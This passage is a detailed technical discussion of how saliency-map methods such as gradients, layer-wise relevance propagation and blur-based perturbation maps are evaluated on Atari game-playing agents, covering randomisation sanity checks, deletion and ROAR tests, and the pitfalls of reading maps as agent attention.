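All three rules conserve relevance, so users must choose among them on other grounds. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) recommend α = 2 and β = 1, partly because the heatmaps are sharp and "nice-looking". They also say that no single rule suits every model and data set. For the Atari agents, Lapuschkin and colleagues chose α = 1 and β = 0, which discards all negative contributions to a unit's activation.

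Their maps of the Breakout agent took these steps:

1. Start with the Q-value of the action the agent prefers.
2. Divide it among the 512 units of the fully connected layer.
3. Divide their relevance among the 3,136 outputs of the third convolutional layer.
4. Continue through the other two convolutional layers to the 28,224 input values. Each unit adds up the shares it receives from all the units above it.
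5. Add up the four frames, divide by the largest absolute score and enlarge the map to the size of the game screen.

The choice of rule matters more than the backward pass. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that in networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input. The Breakout network has only linear layers and ReLUs, so using the basic rule throughout would produce its gradient map multiplied by the frame.

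The basic rule therefore fails on the saturation example just as gradient times input does, despite LRP's reputation for avoiding the gradient's faults. Written with ReLUs, that network computes Q = 28 − Σᵢ i · max(0, 1 − 2xᵢ). The ball switches off unit 4, and the other six units subtract 24 from the constant 28. The basic rule assigns 28 to that constant and −24 to the biases of the six active units, which leaves nothing for any pixel, including the ball's.

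### Relevance on black pixels

The basic rule and the αβ rule both multiply by the input, so they would give no share of the output to Breakout's black background and tunnel, where the input is zero. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore switched to the w² rule, which uses squared weights, in the lowest layer.

A unit with weights (2, 3) that receives a white pixel and a black pixel, (1, 0), outputs 1 · 2 + 0 · 3 = 2. The basic rule gives all of the relevance to the white pixel. The w² rule gives 4/13 to the white pixel and 9/13 to the black pixel, so the black pixel gets more than twice as much even though it added nothing to the output. The flat rule, which their table of rules also lists for the agents' bottom layers, would give each pixel half.

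The 9/13 would be the same if the colours were swapped, so the lowest layer cannot give the ball a larger share for being bright. The maps' focus on the ball must therefore come largely from the higher layers.

The size of the filters also limits how precisely the maps can mark the ball. Even if the higher layers assigned all the relevance to the filter positions that cover a single pixel of the ball, the flat rule would spread it over a patch of 12 by 12 pixels. The w² rule can be more precise if the largest weights of the active filters fall on the ball, but nothing in the rule ensures this.

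The tunnel is harder to interpret. A column of bricks is about four pixels wide in the reduced frame, so a filter that covers a one-column tunnel usually also covers some of the wall beside it. If the remaining bricks activate the filter, the w² rule still puts part of the filter's relevance on the black tunnel. The map doesn't show whether the relevance there comes from the hole or from the edge of the wall.

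### A map on the object and a map of the network

A faithful map does not have to lie on the object. In the same paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on an image classifier that was not a neural network. On some photographs of horses, most of the relevance lay on a line of text in the lower left corner that named the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the data set had such a tag. Cutting the tag out weakened the classifier's decision considerably, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". A method that always marked the horse would have produced more sensible-looking maps but hidden the classifier's reliance on the tag.

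The edits to the photographs make this map convincing. Without such edits, relevance outside the object is ambiguous. In a 2016 paper, Samek and colleagues measured how much relevance fell outside the objects' bounding boxes, and took a high value for chairs and sofas as a sign that the network used the surroundings. In Breakout, the same group counted relevance on the ball as evidence for LRP. Both interpretations may be right, but each assumes the map is trustworthy.

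Adebayo and colleagues proposed checks that avoid this assumption. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. They randomised the weights from the output layer downwards, one block after another, and also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact. In a separate check, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared the maps from these networks with those from normally trained ones.

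Gradient maps changed substantially in both kinds of check. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same maps when the weights were random. Sixt and colleagues later found that a bug in the code had kept these maps identical even after the early layers were randomised, but they confirmed that guided backpropagation ignores the last layer.

Maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a photographed bird after several blocks of the network had random weights. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but with the signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the surviving outline to the multiplication by the image, which dominates the map when the background is zero, as in their pictures of handwritten digits.

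A Breakout frame is an extreme case of such an image. With a black baseline, both methods put all of their scores on the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the other lit parts of the screen, whatever the agent's weights are. Even an agent with random weights would have a map that lies entirely on the objects. The share of saliency on objects is therefore useless for judging these two methods in this game.

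### Rules that barely depend on the later layers

The w² rule avoids that problem in LRP, but the α = 1, β = 0 rule has another. Sixt and colleagues showed that this rule multiplies together one matrix per layer, none with negative entries, and that such products tend towards a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so in the limit the last layers can change only the scale of the map.

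Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 30% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 70 to 30 after one layer, 58 to 42 after two and about 50.5 to 49.5 after five. If it starts on the right, the numbers are reversed, so the maps for two opposite outputs are almost the same after only five layers.

Sixt and colleagues found this in trained classifiers. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, they made one map to explain "Persian cat" and another to explain "King Charles spaniel". With the α = 1, β = 0 rule, the absolute differences between the two normalised maps summed to only 0.000371. They also sent random relevance backwards from the last layer and measured the similarity of the results, with 1 meaning the same direction. In a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, the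 median similarity was above 0.999999. The results also converged with the α = 2, β = 1 rule, but not with the basic rule, because contributions of both signs can keep the maps different.

They tested image classifiers rather than game-playing agents, but their smallest network has only one more layer than the Breakout agent. The Atari maps used the w² rule for the lowest layer and the α = 1, β = 0 rule for the layers above it, and neither rule assigns negative shares. The relevance map for "left" may therefore be almost identical to the map for "right".

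The tunnel's relevance curve was drawn from the same frames throughout, so its rise during training must come from changes in the weights. Those changes could be mostly in the early layers, whose units may have begun to respond more strongly near the wall, and not in the value the output layer assigns to a tunnel. Researchers could test this by putting random weights into the output layer of each saved network and drawing the curve again. If the curve kept its shape, it would not be evidence about the values the agent had learned to assign.

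Beylier and colleagues are aware of the criticism but still use LRP for their main results, because its maps are sharper than gradient maps and take less computation than perturbation maps. They partly address the criticism by tracking how the maps for fixed inputs change during training. An edge detector alone could not cause such changes, but tracking them doesn't show which layers changed.

### The defence of relevance propagation

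Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied to the criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Five of its six authors had also worked on the Breakout study. They start from conflicting test results. Guided backpropagation and LRP do poorly in tests that randomise the weights, but on 1,000 ImageNet photographs they were clearly better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients at finding regions that lowered the score when blurred.

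Their first explanation is that noise makes the randomisation check easy to pass. The check often uses the structural similarity index, which depends on how two maps vary together. Two maps of independent random noise have no covariance, so they count as very different. A method that ignored the network and output random noise would therefore score very well. Gradient maps are speckled, so noise may explain part of their success on the check.

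They also argue that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact. The lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the image, and a random layer above them will usually still depend most on its strongest inputs. Suppose a unit has equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, and the strong ones are five times as large. By their formula, the weak inputs outweigh a positive contribution from the strong ones in at most about 6% of random draws. A faithful map of the randomised network should therefore still mark the same places as a map of the original.

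Their other example, a network with skip connections that carry signals around the randomised layer, does not apply to the Breakout agent, which has no skip connections. But the argument about strong inputs applies well. If the ball strongly activates the early layers, an agent with a random output layer does depend on the ball, and its map should show that. On this defence, the map is not wrong, but it is less informative, because good early layers would be expected to make the ball bright on the map whether or not the later layers had learned anything useful.

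The defence is weaker for the cat and dog example. That network was not randomised, and its scores for the two animals came from different weights in the last layer, so Binder and colleagues' arguments about random weights do not explain why the two maps were nearly identical. Binder and colleagues also accept that changing the parameters should change the explanation. They recommend the check as a yes-or-no test of whether it does, but not as a way to rank methods that pass.

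Other studies found that the outcome depends on how one runs the check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and both gave clearly different maps for a random network, so guided backpropagation passed the check on this task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results vary with the method of randomisation, but that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomisation.

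### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has improved LRP but has not settled the dispute. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) converts saliency maps into versions that are guaranteed to withstand small changes to the image. Deleting the pixels marked by LRP and by RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image, caused the steepest initial drop in the classifier's confidence. This supports LRP as a guide to which pixels matter, at least for photographs and the LRP rules tested.

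Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a trained network into two parts with no negative weights, whose difference is the original output, and ran LRP on the result. Their SplitLRP maps hardly changed after they randomised the last three layers. On the VGG-16 classifier, the map's brightest point fell on the object in 87% of cases, against 46% for a random map. Yet removing the pixels that SplitLRP ranked highest affected the classifier less than removing randomly ranked ones. Scattered deletions damage the whole image, which may make the random ranking look better than it is, but the result is still a good reason not to use the position of the brightest point as a measure of faithfulness.

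*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) offers a partial reconciliation. It describes the αβ rule as a game in which two players route relevance from the output to the input, and compares the routes instead of the final pictures. When random weights replace the learned ones, the routes change almost as much as they would between two unrelated random networks, but the pictures change less. In a vision transformer with fully randomised weights, the αβ map still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, the highest of all the methods compared. The paper concedes that "the map-level failure stands". The routes contain information that someone who sees only the picture cannot recover.

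Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers to report at least one randomisation check and at least one measure of faithfulness with every such map. They advise against making strong claims about a model's reasoning based on a method that is largely insensitive to the model's parameters.

*Playing the Network Backward* also measured the effect of tuning a map to lie on the object. Its standard αβ map of the vision transformer had a localisation score of 0.509, where 1 would mean that all the relevance was inside the object's outline. A sharper version raised this to 0.711, the best of any method, but worsened the deletion score, where lower is better, from 6.97 to 7.48. AttnLRP, a form of LRP made for transformers, had the best deletion score, 6.43, but a localisation score of only 0.644. The plain gradient was the worst of these four on both measures, with 0.411 for localisation and 8.08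 for deletion. Moving relevance onto the object improved the map up to a point, but moving more of it removed evidence that the network had used.

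## Methods that remove part of the frame

A more direct way to find out whether an agent uses the ball is to erase the ball and run the network again. To make a perturbation map, researchers do this for each part of the frame in turn and score the part by how much the output changes. The method doesn't require access to the network's internals, so it works for any agent. Greydanus and colleagues designed a widely used version for Atari agents because they found gradient maps hard to read.

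### From a blurred patch to a map

Their agents were actor-critics that received one frame of 80 by 80 pixels at a time and kept information about earlier frames in an internal memory. To score a place (i, j) in the latest frame I, they took these steps:

1. Make a copy A of the whole frame, softened by a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.
2. Make a mask M, a round spot that is strongest at (i, j) and fades outwards as a Gaussian with a variance of 25, which is a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
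3. Blend the two frames pixel by pixel, so that the blurred copy shows through only under the spot: I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M.
4. Run the network on I′, leaving the earlier frames as they were, and compare the outputs.
5. Repeat this at every fifth pixel in both directions and enlarge the result to the size of the frame.

The actor's map and the critic's map use the scores

S_π = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

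S_V = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here V is the critic's output, and π is the actor's list of logits, the raw scores that go into the softmax. Greydanus and colleagues found that logits gave sharper maps than probabilities. Blurring 16 × 16 = 256 places takes 256 extra runs of the network per map, whereas a gradient map takes one backward pass.

The blur has been described as adding uncertainty about where things are. That description fits a large object, but blurring the tiny ball nearly deletes it, because only about 3% of the brightness remains at the ball's position.

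### A derivative in one direction

Greydanus and colleagues also explain why such a map might improve on the gradient. To first order, blurring a patch changes the critic's output by

V(I′) − V(I) ≈ Σₚ Mₚ · (Aₚ − Iₚ) · ∂V/∂xₚ

Blurring a patch gives the derivative in a single direction, from the original frame toward the blurred one. They hypothesise that their maps are easier to interpret because a local blur is a meaningful change, whereas the plain gradient can point to changes that would never appear in a game.

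The factor (Aₚ − Iₚ) is zero wherever the frame already matches its blurred copy, so a pixel in the middle of an empty black area adds nothing to the sum, however large its derivative is. To first order, the method resembles gradient times input with the blurred frame in place of the black baseline.

But the first-order formula holds only for small changes, and erasing the ball is a large one. In the saturating seven-pixel network, the derivative at the ball is 0, so the formula gives an effect of 0, yet blacking out the ball lowers the output from 4 to 0. The perturbation map is right in this case because the derivative argument fails, which suggests that some of its advantage comes from the size of the step and not its direction. Also, a smudged ball never appears in the game.

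For the network that estimates the ball's position, the perturbation map has the same dark centre as the gradient map, despite the large step. When the blurred ball is centred on pixel 4, blacking out that pixel leaves the image symmetric, so the estimate stays at 4. Blacking out pixel 3 or 5 moves the estimate by 0.07.

### Pong and the hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues compared their maps with gradient maps in a figure that shows both for an actor-critic agent. They judged the maps by eye and did not report how much saliency fell on the ball with either method.

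Their most surprising map came from a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the ball was approaching, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. After the agent played the winning shot, the saliency centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball and the opponent move deterministically, so the agent needs little new information about them from each frame. They conclude that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that worked against this one opponent.

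Blurring the ball could have hardly any effect on the agent's choice even if the agent tracks the ball closely. The blur affects only the latest frame, and the agent's memory still holds what it saw of the ball's path before that. In a separate experiment, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the memory vector by 1% and found that this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. That fits the idea that the agent keeps the ball's path in memory, though they call the result preliminary. Hiding the ball for several frames in a row would better test whether the agent needs it.

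Maier and colleagues point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps in only one experiment, where they had inserted the important feature themselves. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame and used the pixels' brightness to encode the move that a strong expert agent would most probably make. They then trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents received random hints, so they had to learn from the game itself. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the control agents from the others by watching them play. The maps differed clearly in all three games tested.

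Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, first without saliency maps and later with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The correct answer was the control agent.

| | Can't tell | Agent with real hints | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency map | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. Before seeing the maps, 67.7% of the students said that the overfit agent relied mainly on the ball, and the same percentage said the hint pixels once they had the maps. No group watched the plain videos twice, so a second viewing may account for some of the improvement, but many students said they changed their minds because of the dots at the top. The experiment is good evidence that a perturbation map can show when an agent relies on an isolated feature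 at the edge of the frame. It provides little evidence about whether the map can separate a two-pixel ball from the pixels next to it.

### What a blur cannot show

Blurring an empty black area changes nothing, so the score there is zero for every network, including one that would react strongly if a ball appeared. A perturbation map therefore cannot show that a network responds to an object's absence, though a gradient map sometimes can. The same problem occurs inside a large, evenly coloured object.

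A narrow tunnel is a partial exception. A gap of four pixels is small compared with the blur, so the blur smears the neighbouring bricks into it and raises its centre to about half their brightness. Greydanus and colleagues saw the critic's map light up at the far left of the Breakout wall and stay lit for the next 70 frames. But the blur there both puts some brick back and softens the edges of the bricks that remain, so the map doesn't show which change the critic responded to.

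The mask is also far larger than the ball. Suppose an agent responds only to the ball, in proportion to how much of it remains. The score at a distance of r pixels from the ball is then proportional to exp(−r²/25), which falls to half at about 4 pixels. This produces a bright disc roughly 8 pixels wide around a ball of two pixels, with about 97% of the saliency outside the ball. The disc should be brightest at the ball, which is not true of the gradient maps in the Breakout study, but the method samples only every fifth pixel, so the peak can land two or three pixels away.

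The pixels that replace the original ones can also add false information, so the output may change because of what they add rather than what they cover. Greydanus and colleagues warn that a grey square might make a classifier more confident that a photograph contains an elephant, and they chose a blur to avoid such effects. In Breakout, a black square over the wall looks like a hole, and a grey square on the black background could look like a brick.

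Another limit is that the score S_π adds up the changes in the logits of all the actions, so it cannot separate a change in how good the situation looks from a change in which action looks best. Huber and colleagues applied this method to DQNs, using Q-values instead of logits, and found that its maps changed little when they gave the output layer random weights. When they scored only the Q-value of the chosen action, the maps depended much more on that layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference.

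SARFA, a later method, scores a patch by how much it favours the chosen action over the others. None of the SARFA maps Huber and colleagues examined for Pac-Man marked the score display, although the other methods often did. The score is a good clue to how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to decide where to turn. Masking a whole object instead of a fixed disc assigns the result to that object, which by design removes any difference between the ball and its surroundings.

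### Removing pixels in order

The same operation can serve to compare maps made by other methods. If a map ranks pixels correctly, removing its top-ranked pixels should damage the output quickly. This is the idea of the deletion test, which Samek and colleagues put into a general form in their 2015 paper. They divided the image into patches, replaced them with random noise from the most to the least relevant, and recorded the score f of the predicted label after each step. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, the result for one image is

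AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

where k runs from 0 to L. AOPC stands for the area over the perturbation curve, and a higher value is better. If three replacements take the score from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the result is (0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.43. If they take it only to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the result is 0.18.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections and replaced up to 100 patches of 9 by 9 pixels, about 16% of each image. LRP scored highest on all three. On one collection, SUN397, the gradient maps did worse than a random order, though the same network's gradient maps did better than random, at least at first, on photographs from the collection it was trained on. Samek and colleagues suggest that gradient maps do worst on unfamiliar images, where training has not shaped the function's small local variations.

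In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek and colleagues report the same kind of test for GoogleNet on the first 5,040 images of the 2012 ImageNet data set. Replacing 9 by 9 patches with noise lowered the score much faster in the order given by LRP than in the order given by the gradient. LRP also did better than the gradient when they deleted words from 4,154 text documents.

These researchers had helped to develop LRP, but the test doesn't depend on its rules. It does favour methods that define importance the same way the test does. A gradient describes one particular change to the pixels, whereas the test measures how well a method finds patches where almost any change would lower the score. Samek and colleagues make this point themselves. The gradient's poor result is therefore good evidence against reading its map as a list of the pixels that mattered, but it doesn't show that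 the derivatives are poor at predicting the effects of small changes.

### Damaged images and retrained networks

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, raise a more basic objection. When thousands of pixels are missing, a network may fail because the image is unlike anything in its training data, rather than because the image has lost important information. They removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, and a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

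ROAR (short for "remove and retrain") removes each map's top-ranked pixels from every training and test image and then trains new networks from scratch. If a map is good, removing those pixels should cause a large drop in accuracy even after retraining. On three collections of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels at every level of removal. Plain SmoothGrad was no better than random. A variant that squares the gradients before averaging them did far better.

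Hooker and colleagues also built a small data set with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Removing inputs in that order without retraining the model still lowered accuracy quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

Retraining has a drawback, because it produces a different network from the one the map describes. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels can give the new network clues. This would be a severe problem in Breakout. If a good map marked the ball in every frame and the test painted those pixels grey, a new agent could learn to follow the grey spot. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey,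 cites a finding that the ranking of methods under ROAR depends on whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first. For a question about one particular agent, a test without retraining is still more relevant, provided that the damaged frames resemble something the agent could have seen.

### Tests on game-playing agents

Huber and colleagues compared five perturbation methods, but no gradient maps, on DQNs that played Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states from each game. The methods were SARFA, the blur of Greydanus and colleagues, occlusion, RISE and LIME, which switches segments of the image on and off and fits a simple model to the results.

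They thought deletion was too similar to how these maps are made, so they reversed it. They started with a frame of solid black or random noise and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, most relevant first. A good map should make the output rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. They measured both the Q-value, which estimates how good the situation is, and the advantage, which is the chosen action's Q-value minus the average over all actions.

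No method did well throughout, and the colour of the covering had a large effect. These are the mean areas for the Q-value in Pac-Man:

| Map | Starting from black | Starting from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Blur (Greydanus and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Random ranking | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Maps made with black squares did far better than a random ranking when the test began with a black frame, but worse than random when it began with noise. Grey squares gave the opposite result. The test therefore partly measures whether it uses the same sort of covering as the map. For the advantage, SARFA with black circles was the best method in three of the four games when the test began with a black frame.

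In Breakout, one version of LIME had the largest area under the Q-value curve on black, 7.48 (standard deviation 9.6), compared with 2.13 for a random ranking and 3.04 for the blur. Huber and colleagues divided each curve by the Q-value of the intact frame, so every curve ends at 1. An area of 7.48 therefore means that partly covered frames often received much higher Q-values than intact ones. Hooker and colleagues' objection applies here, because an agent that assigns several times the usual Q-value to a mostly black screen is responding to frames it was never trained to evaluate.

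Huber and colleagues also tuned each method on ten selected states. For the blur, a radius of 2 pixels had the best combined score, 3.08, while a radius of 5, which matches the spacing Greydanus and colleagues used, scored −0.84. This supports the complaint about the size of the mask, but the smaller radius took almost six times as long to compute. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats Huber and colleagues' advice to decide first what kind of perturbation suits the task.

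The best source for a deletion test that includes plain gradients is Helmboldt's (2022) master's thesis, *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. Helmboldt trained two Breakout agents, with average scores of 38 and 380. At every step of a game, a program made a saliency map, blacked out the top-ranked pixels, and had the agent choose its move from the altered frames. Helmboldt recorded the share of pixels that had to be blacked out before the agent's score fell to 5% of normal, about the level of random play.

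| Method | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Plain gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| LIME, first segmentation | Not reached | 1.4% |
| LIME, second segmentation | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| SmoothGrad | Not reached | Not reached |

"Not reached" means that deleting up to 10% of the pixels was not enough. For the stronger agent, 0.5% of the frame is about 35 pixels and 1.5% is about 106. With LRP, the deleted pixels covered the whole ball in every frame, along with part of the paddle. With the plain gradient, they covered the ball in only some frames, so the ball flickered, and they also included a few pixels of the lowest bricks.

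Painting a black pixel black changes nothing, so when a gradient map is brighter beside the ball than on it, the first deletions fall on the dark surroundings and have no effect. The gradient needed three to five times as many pixels as LRP, as one would expect if many of its top-ranked pixels were empty screen. SmoothGrad was the extreme case, with deletions mainly on background that was already black, and the stronger agent never dropped below 13% of its normal score. But because deleting dark pixels has no effect, the test also cannot show whether any of them mattered to the agent.

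The evidence has other weaknesses. Helmboldt played only one game for each method and deletion level, and the weaker agent's curves swing so widely that its 0.3% for LRP comes from a brief dip. The thesis also modified LRP at the first layer so that a pixel's relevance wouldn't depend on its brightness. Nobody can play Breakout without seeing the ball, so any method that marks the ball will do well.

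The result for RISE is harder to explain. Its top-ranked pixels lay in the brick wall, and both agents failed when those pixels were removed, although the ball and paddle were still visible. Helmboldt concludes that the agents use those bricks as points of reference. But the black hole in the wall could equally have confused them, especially if the pattern of missing bricks never occurs in play. Removing the same number of bricks in a pattern that does occur would help distinguish the two explanations.

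## What a gradient map of an Atari frame can and cannot tell a reader

A gradient map of an Atari frame shows where a slight change of brightness would alter one chosen output. Most people who look at such a map want to know something else, such as what the agent is watching or trying to do. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* collects 46 claims that researchers made from saliency maps. In all 46, they took the bright areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. They backed up only 3 of the 46 with further evidence, which in one case was more runs of the same game. Twenty-one of the claims were based on gradient maps, more than on any other kind of map, and nobody had tested any of those 21.

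### Dark objects

One of those untested claims concerns Freeway, a game in which the player walks a chicken across a busy road. Bogdanovic and colleagues (2015) wrote that an agent correctly ignored a line of distant cars and focused on nearer, more dangerous ones. The distant cars may be dark on the gradient map because the agent ignores them, because their detectors are saturated, or because the chosen output depends on their position in a way that extra brightness doesn't change. Erasing those cars and running the network again would separate the first explanation from the other two.

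Sometimes an object is dark on the map because the agent doesn't use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained an agent on Atari Pinball, and late in training its relevance maps stopped highlighting the flippers, the levers that normally keep the ball in play. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the agent nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch, without ever needing the flippers. The maps suggested where to look, but watching the play was necessary to confirm that the flippers were unused. Watching an agent play Breakout can lead to the opposite conclusion about the ball. If the agent returns the ball reliably, it must be using the ball's position, even if the ball is dark on the gradient map.

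### Bright empty places

Readers tend to explain a bright patch on an empty part of the screen by what the agent does next. Yang and colleagues (2018), whose claims are also in the survey, did this with a two-tone version of the gradient map. In Ms. Pac-Man, they interpreted a bright patch at a tunnel exit with nothing moving in it as a prediction of where the character would come out. In the racing game Enduro, they interpreted a bright patch off the road as a lapse of focus caused by smog. Nothing in the two maps distinguishes a prediction from a lapse of focus.

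Another map of Enduro gives better grounds for treating a highlighted place as meaningful before an object arrives there. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) split a DQN into a value stream and an advantage stream and drew a gradient map for each. The value map was bright on the score and along the road, particularly at the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was nearly dark when no car was in front and lit up when one was immediately ahead.

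This reading is more plausible than the one about where the Breakout ball ought to be. A car coming over the horizon starts as a few changed pixels, so the small change that a derivative describes is fairly close to something that happens in the game. In Breakout, a faint second ball never fades in beside the first. Cars also enter Enduro in a known place, whereas the Breakout ball can be almost anywhere. But Wang and colleagues showed only two moments of play and changed nothing in the frames, so their claim is also one of the survey's untested ones. It could be tested by painting a small car on the horizon and a patch of the same size on the verge. If the claim is right, the value should change much more in response to the car.

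Saliency that spills onto a neighbouring object is harder to spot than saliency on empty screen. In their custom Pong, Beylier and colleagues suspected that saliency from a paddle near the top wall had counted as attention to the score display. Sorting the frames by the paddle's height would be an easy check. If the display is bright in the saliency map only when the paddle is close to it, the saliency probably comes from the paddle. If it is just as bright when the paddle is at the bottom of the screen, spill from the paddle cannot be the reason.

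### Strategies that leave no mark

The blank tunnel on the Breakout gradient maps does not show that the agents had no tunnel strategy, because each map covers a single frame and a strategy is a pattern across many. The derivative at a cleared pixel measures the effect of brightening that black pixel slightly, which is a very different change from putting the brick back. Recording where an agent sends the ball is a more direct way to find out whether it digs tunnels on purpose.

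A bright tunnel is no easier to interpret. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) built agents with an attention module, an extra set of layers whose activations serve as a saliency map. One agent's map lit up at the end of a tunnel as soon as the tunnel was complete, which they took as a sign that the agent saw shooting through it as a good strategy. Another agent's map lit up over the upper part of the wall after many bricks had gone. They speculated that this agent had no concept of a tunnel and simply struck where it had struck before. Both explanations are consistent with an agent that keeps hitting the same column.

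*Exploratory Not Explanatory* tested the tunnel claim by changing the game. The researchers used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that let them set the position of every object. They chose an agent whose map was bright around a gap in the bricks. The gap became less bright when they shifted the whole wall left and brighter when they shifted it right. The paddle was on the right in the original frame, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the bright pattern still did not follow the gap.

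This is good evidence that the saliency depended on the location rather than on the tunnel itself. It is weaker evidence about the agent's aims, because the experiment compared only saliency maps, and the agent might still have sent the ball through the shifted gap.

### Which output the map describes

A Q-value combines the worth of the situation with the worth of the action. The network of Wang and colleagues makes the split explicit:

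Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A(s, a′) over all actions a′)

Averaging both sides over the actions leaves V(s), so V is the average Q-value. The choice between two actions depends only on the difference of their Q-values, in which V cancels. Here are some invented gradients for two pixels in a Breakout frame:

| Pixel | Q(left) | Q(right) | Average | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
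| On the last brick in a column | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| At the edge of the ball | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

On the map for Q(left), the brick is more than seven times as bright as the edge of the ball. But the brick has no influence on whether the agent goes left or right, so it is dark on the map of the difference between Q(left) and Q(right), where the ball's edge stands out.

Wang and colleagues report that after training on the Atari game Seaquest, the Q-values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average value of the situation was about 15. A large output does not necessarily have a large gradient, but a map of one Q-value in that game probably shows almost entirely what makes the situation good or bad.

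Adding the same amount to every output of the advantage stream changes no Q-value, because the formula subtracts the average of those outputs. Wang and colleagues drew their advantage map from the stream's output for the preferred action. If they used that output before the subtraction, some of the map's brightness may reflect changes that affect no Q-value. Subtracting the average before computing the gradient would remove that part.

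Agents that learn a policy directly have the same problem with their logits, the scores before the softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can add any function g of the image to every logit:

z̃ₐ(x) = zₐ(x) + g(x)

Adding the same function g of the frame to every logit zₐ leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and so cancels. But it changes the gradient of every logit by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

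Suppose the logits for left and right are 2x₁ + 10x₂ and −2x₁ + 10x₂. Pixel 2 is five times as bright as pixel 1 on the gradient map of either logit, yet the policy depends only on x₁. Perturbation maps that compare logits have the same problem. The formula of Greydanus and colleagues gives a score of ½(10² + 10²) = 100 for raising x₂ by 1 and a score of 4 for raising x₁ by 1, although only the change in x₁ affects what the agent does.

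*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that this can happen in a full-sized image classifier. It altered a VGG19 network so that its logits changed but its probabilities stayed the same. Heatmaps based on the logits then always marked the upper left corner, whatever the image showed, while heatmaps based on the probabilities were unchanged. The alteration was deliberate, and ordinary training may produce nothing so extreme. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants a known trigger in a network to test whether attribution maps find it. It reports that gradient methods located the trigger better when they were applied to logits than when they were applied to probabilities.

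For a policy, the difference between two logits avoids both problems. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the shared term g cancels, and it does not flatten out as a probability approaches 1. Q-values are less arbitrary than logits because training ties them to actual rewards, so the common part of their gradients reflects the value of the situation rather than the choice of action.

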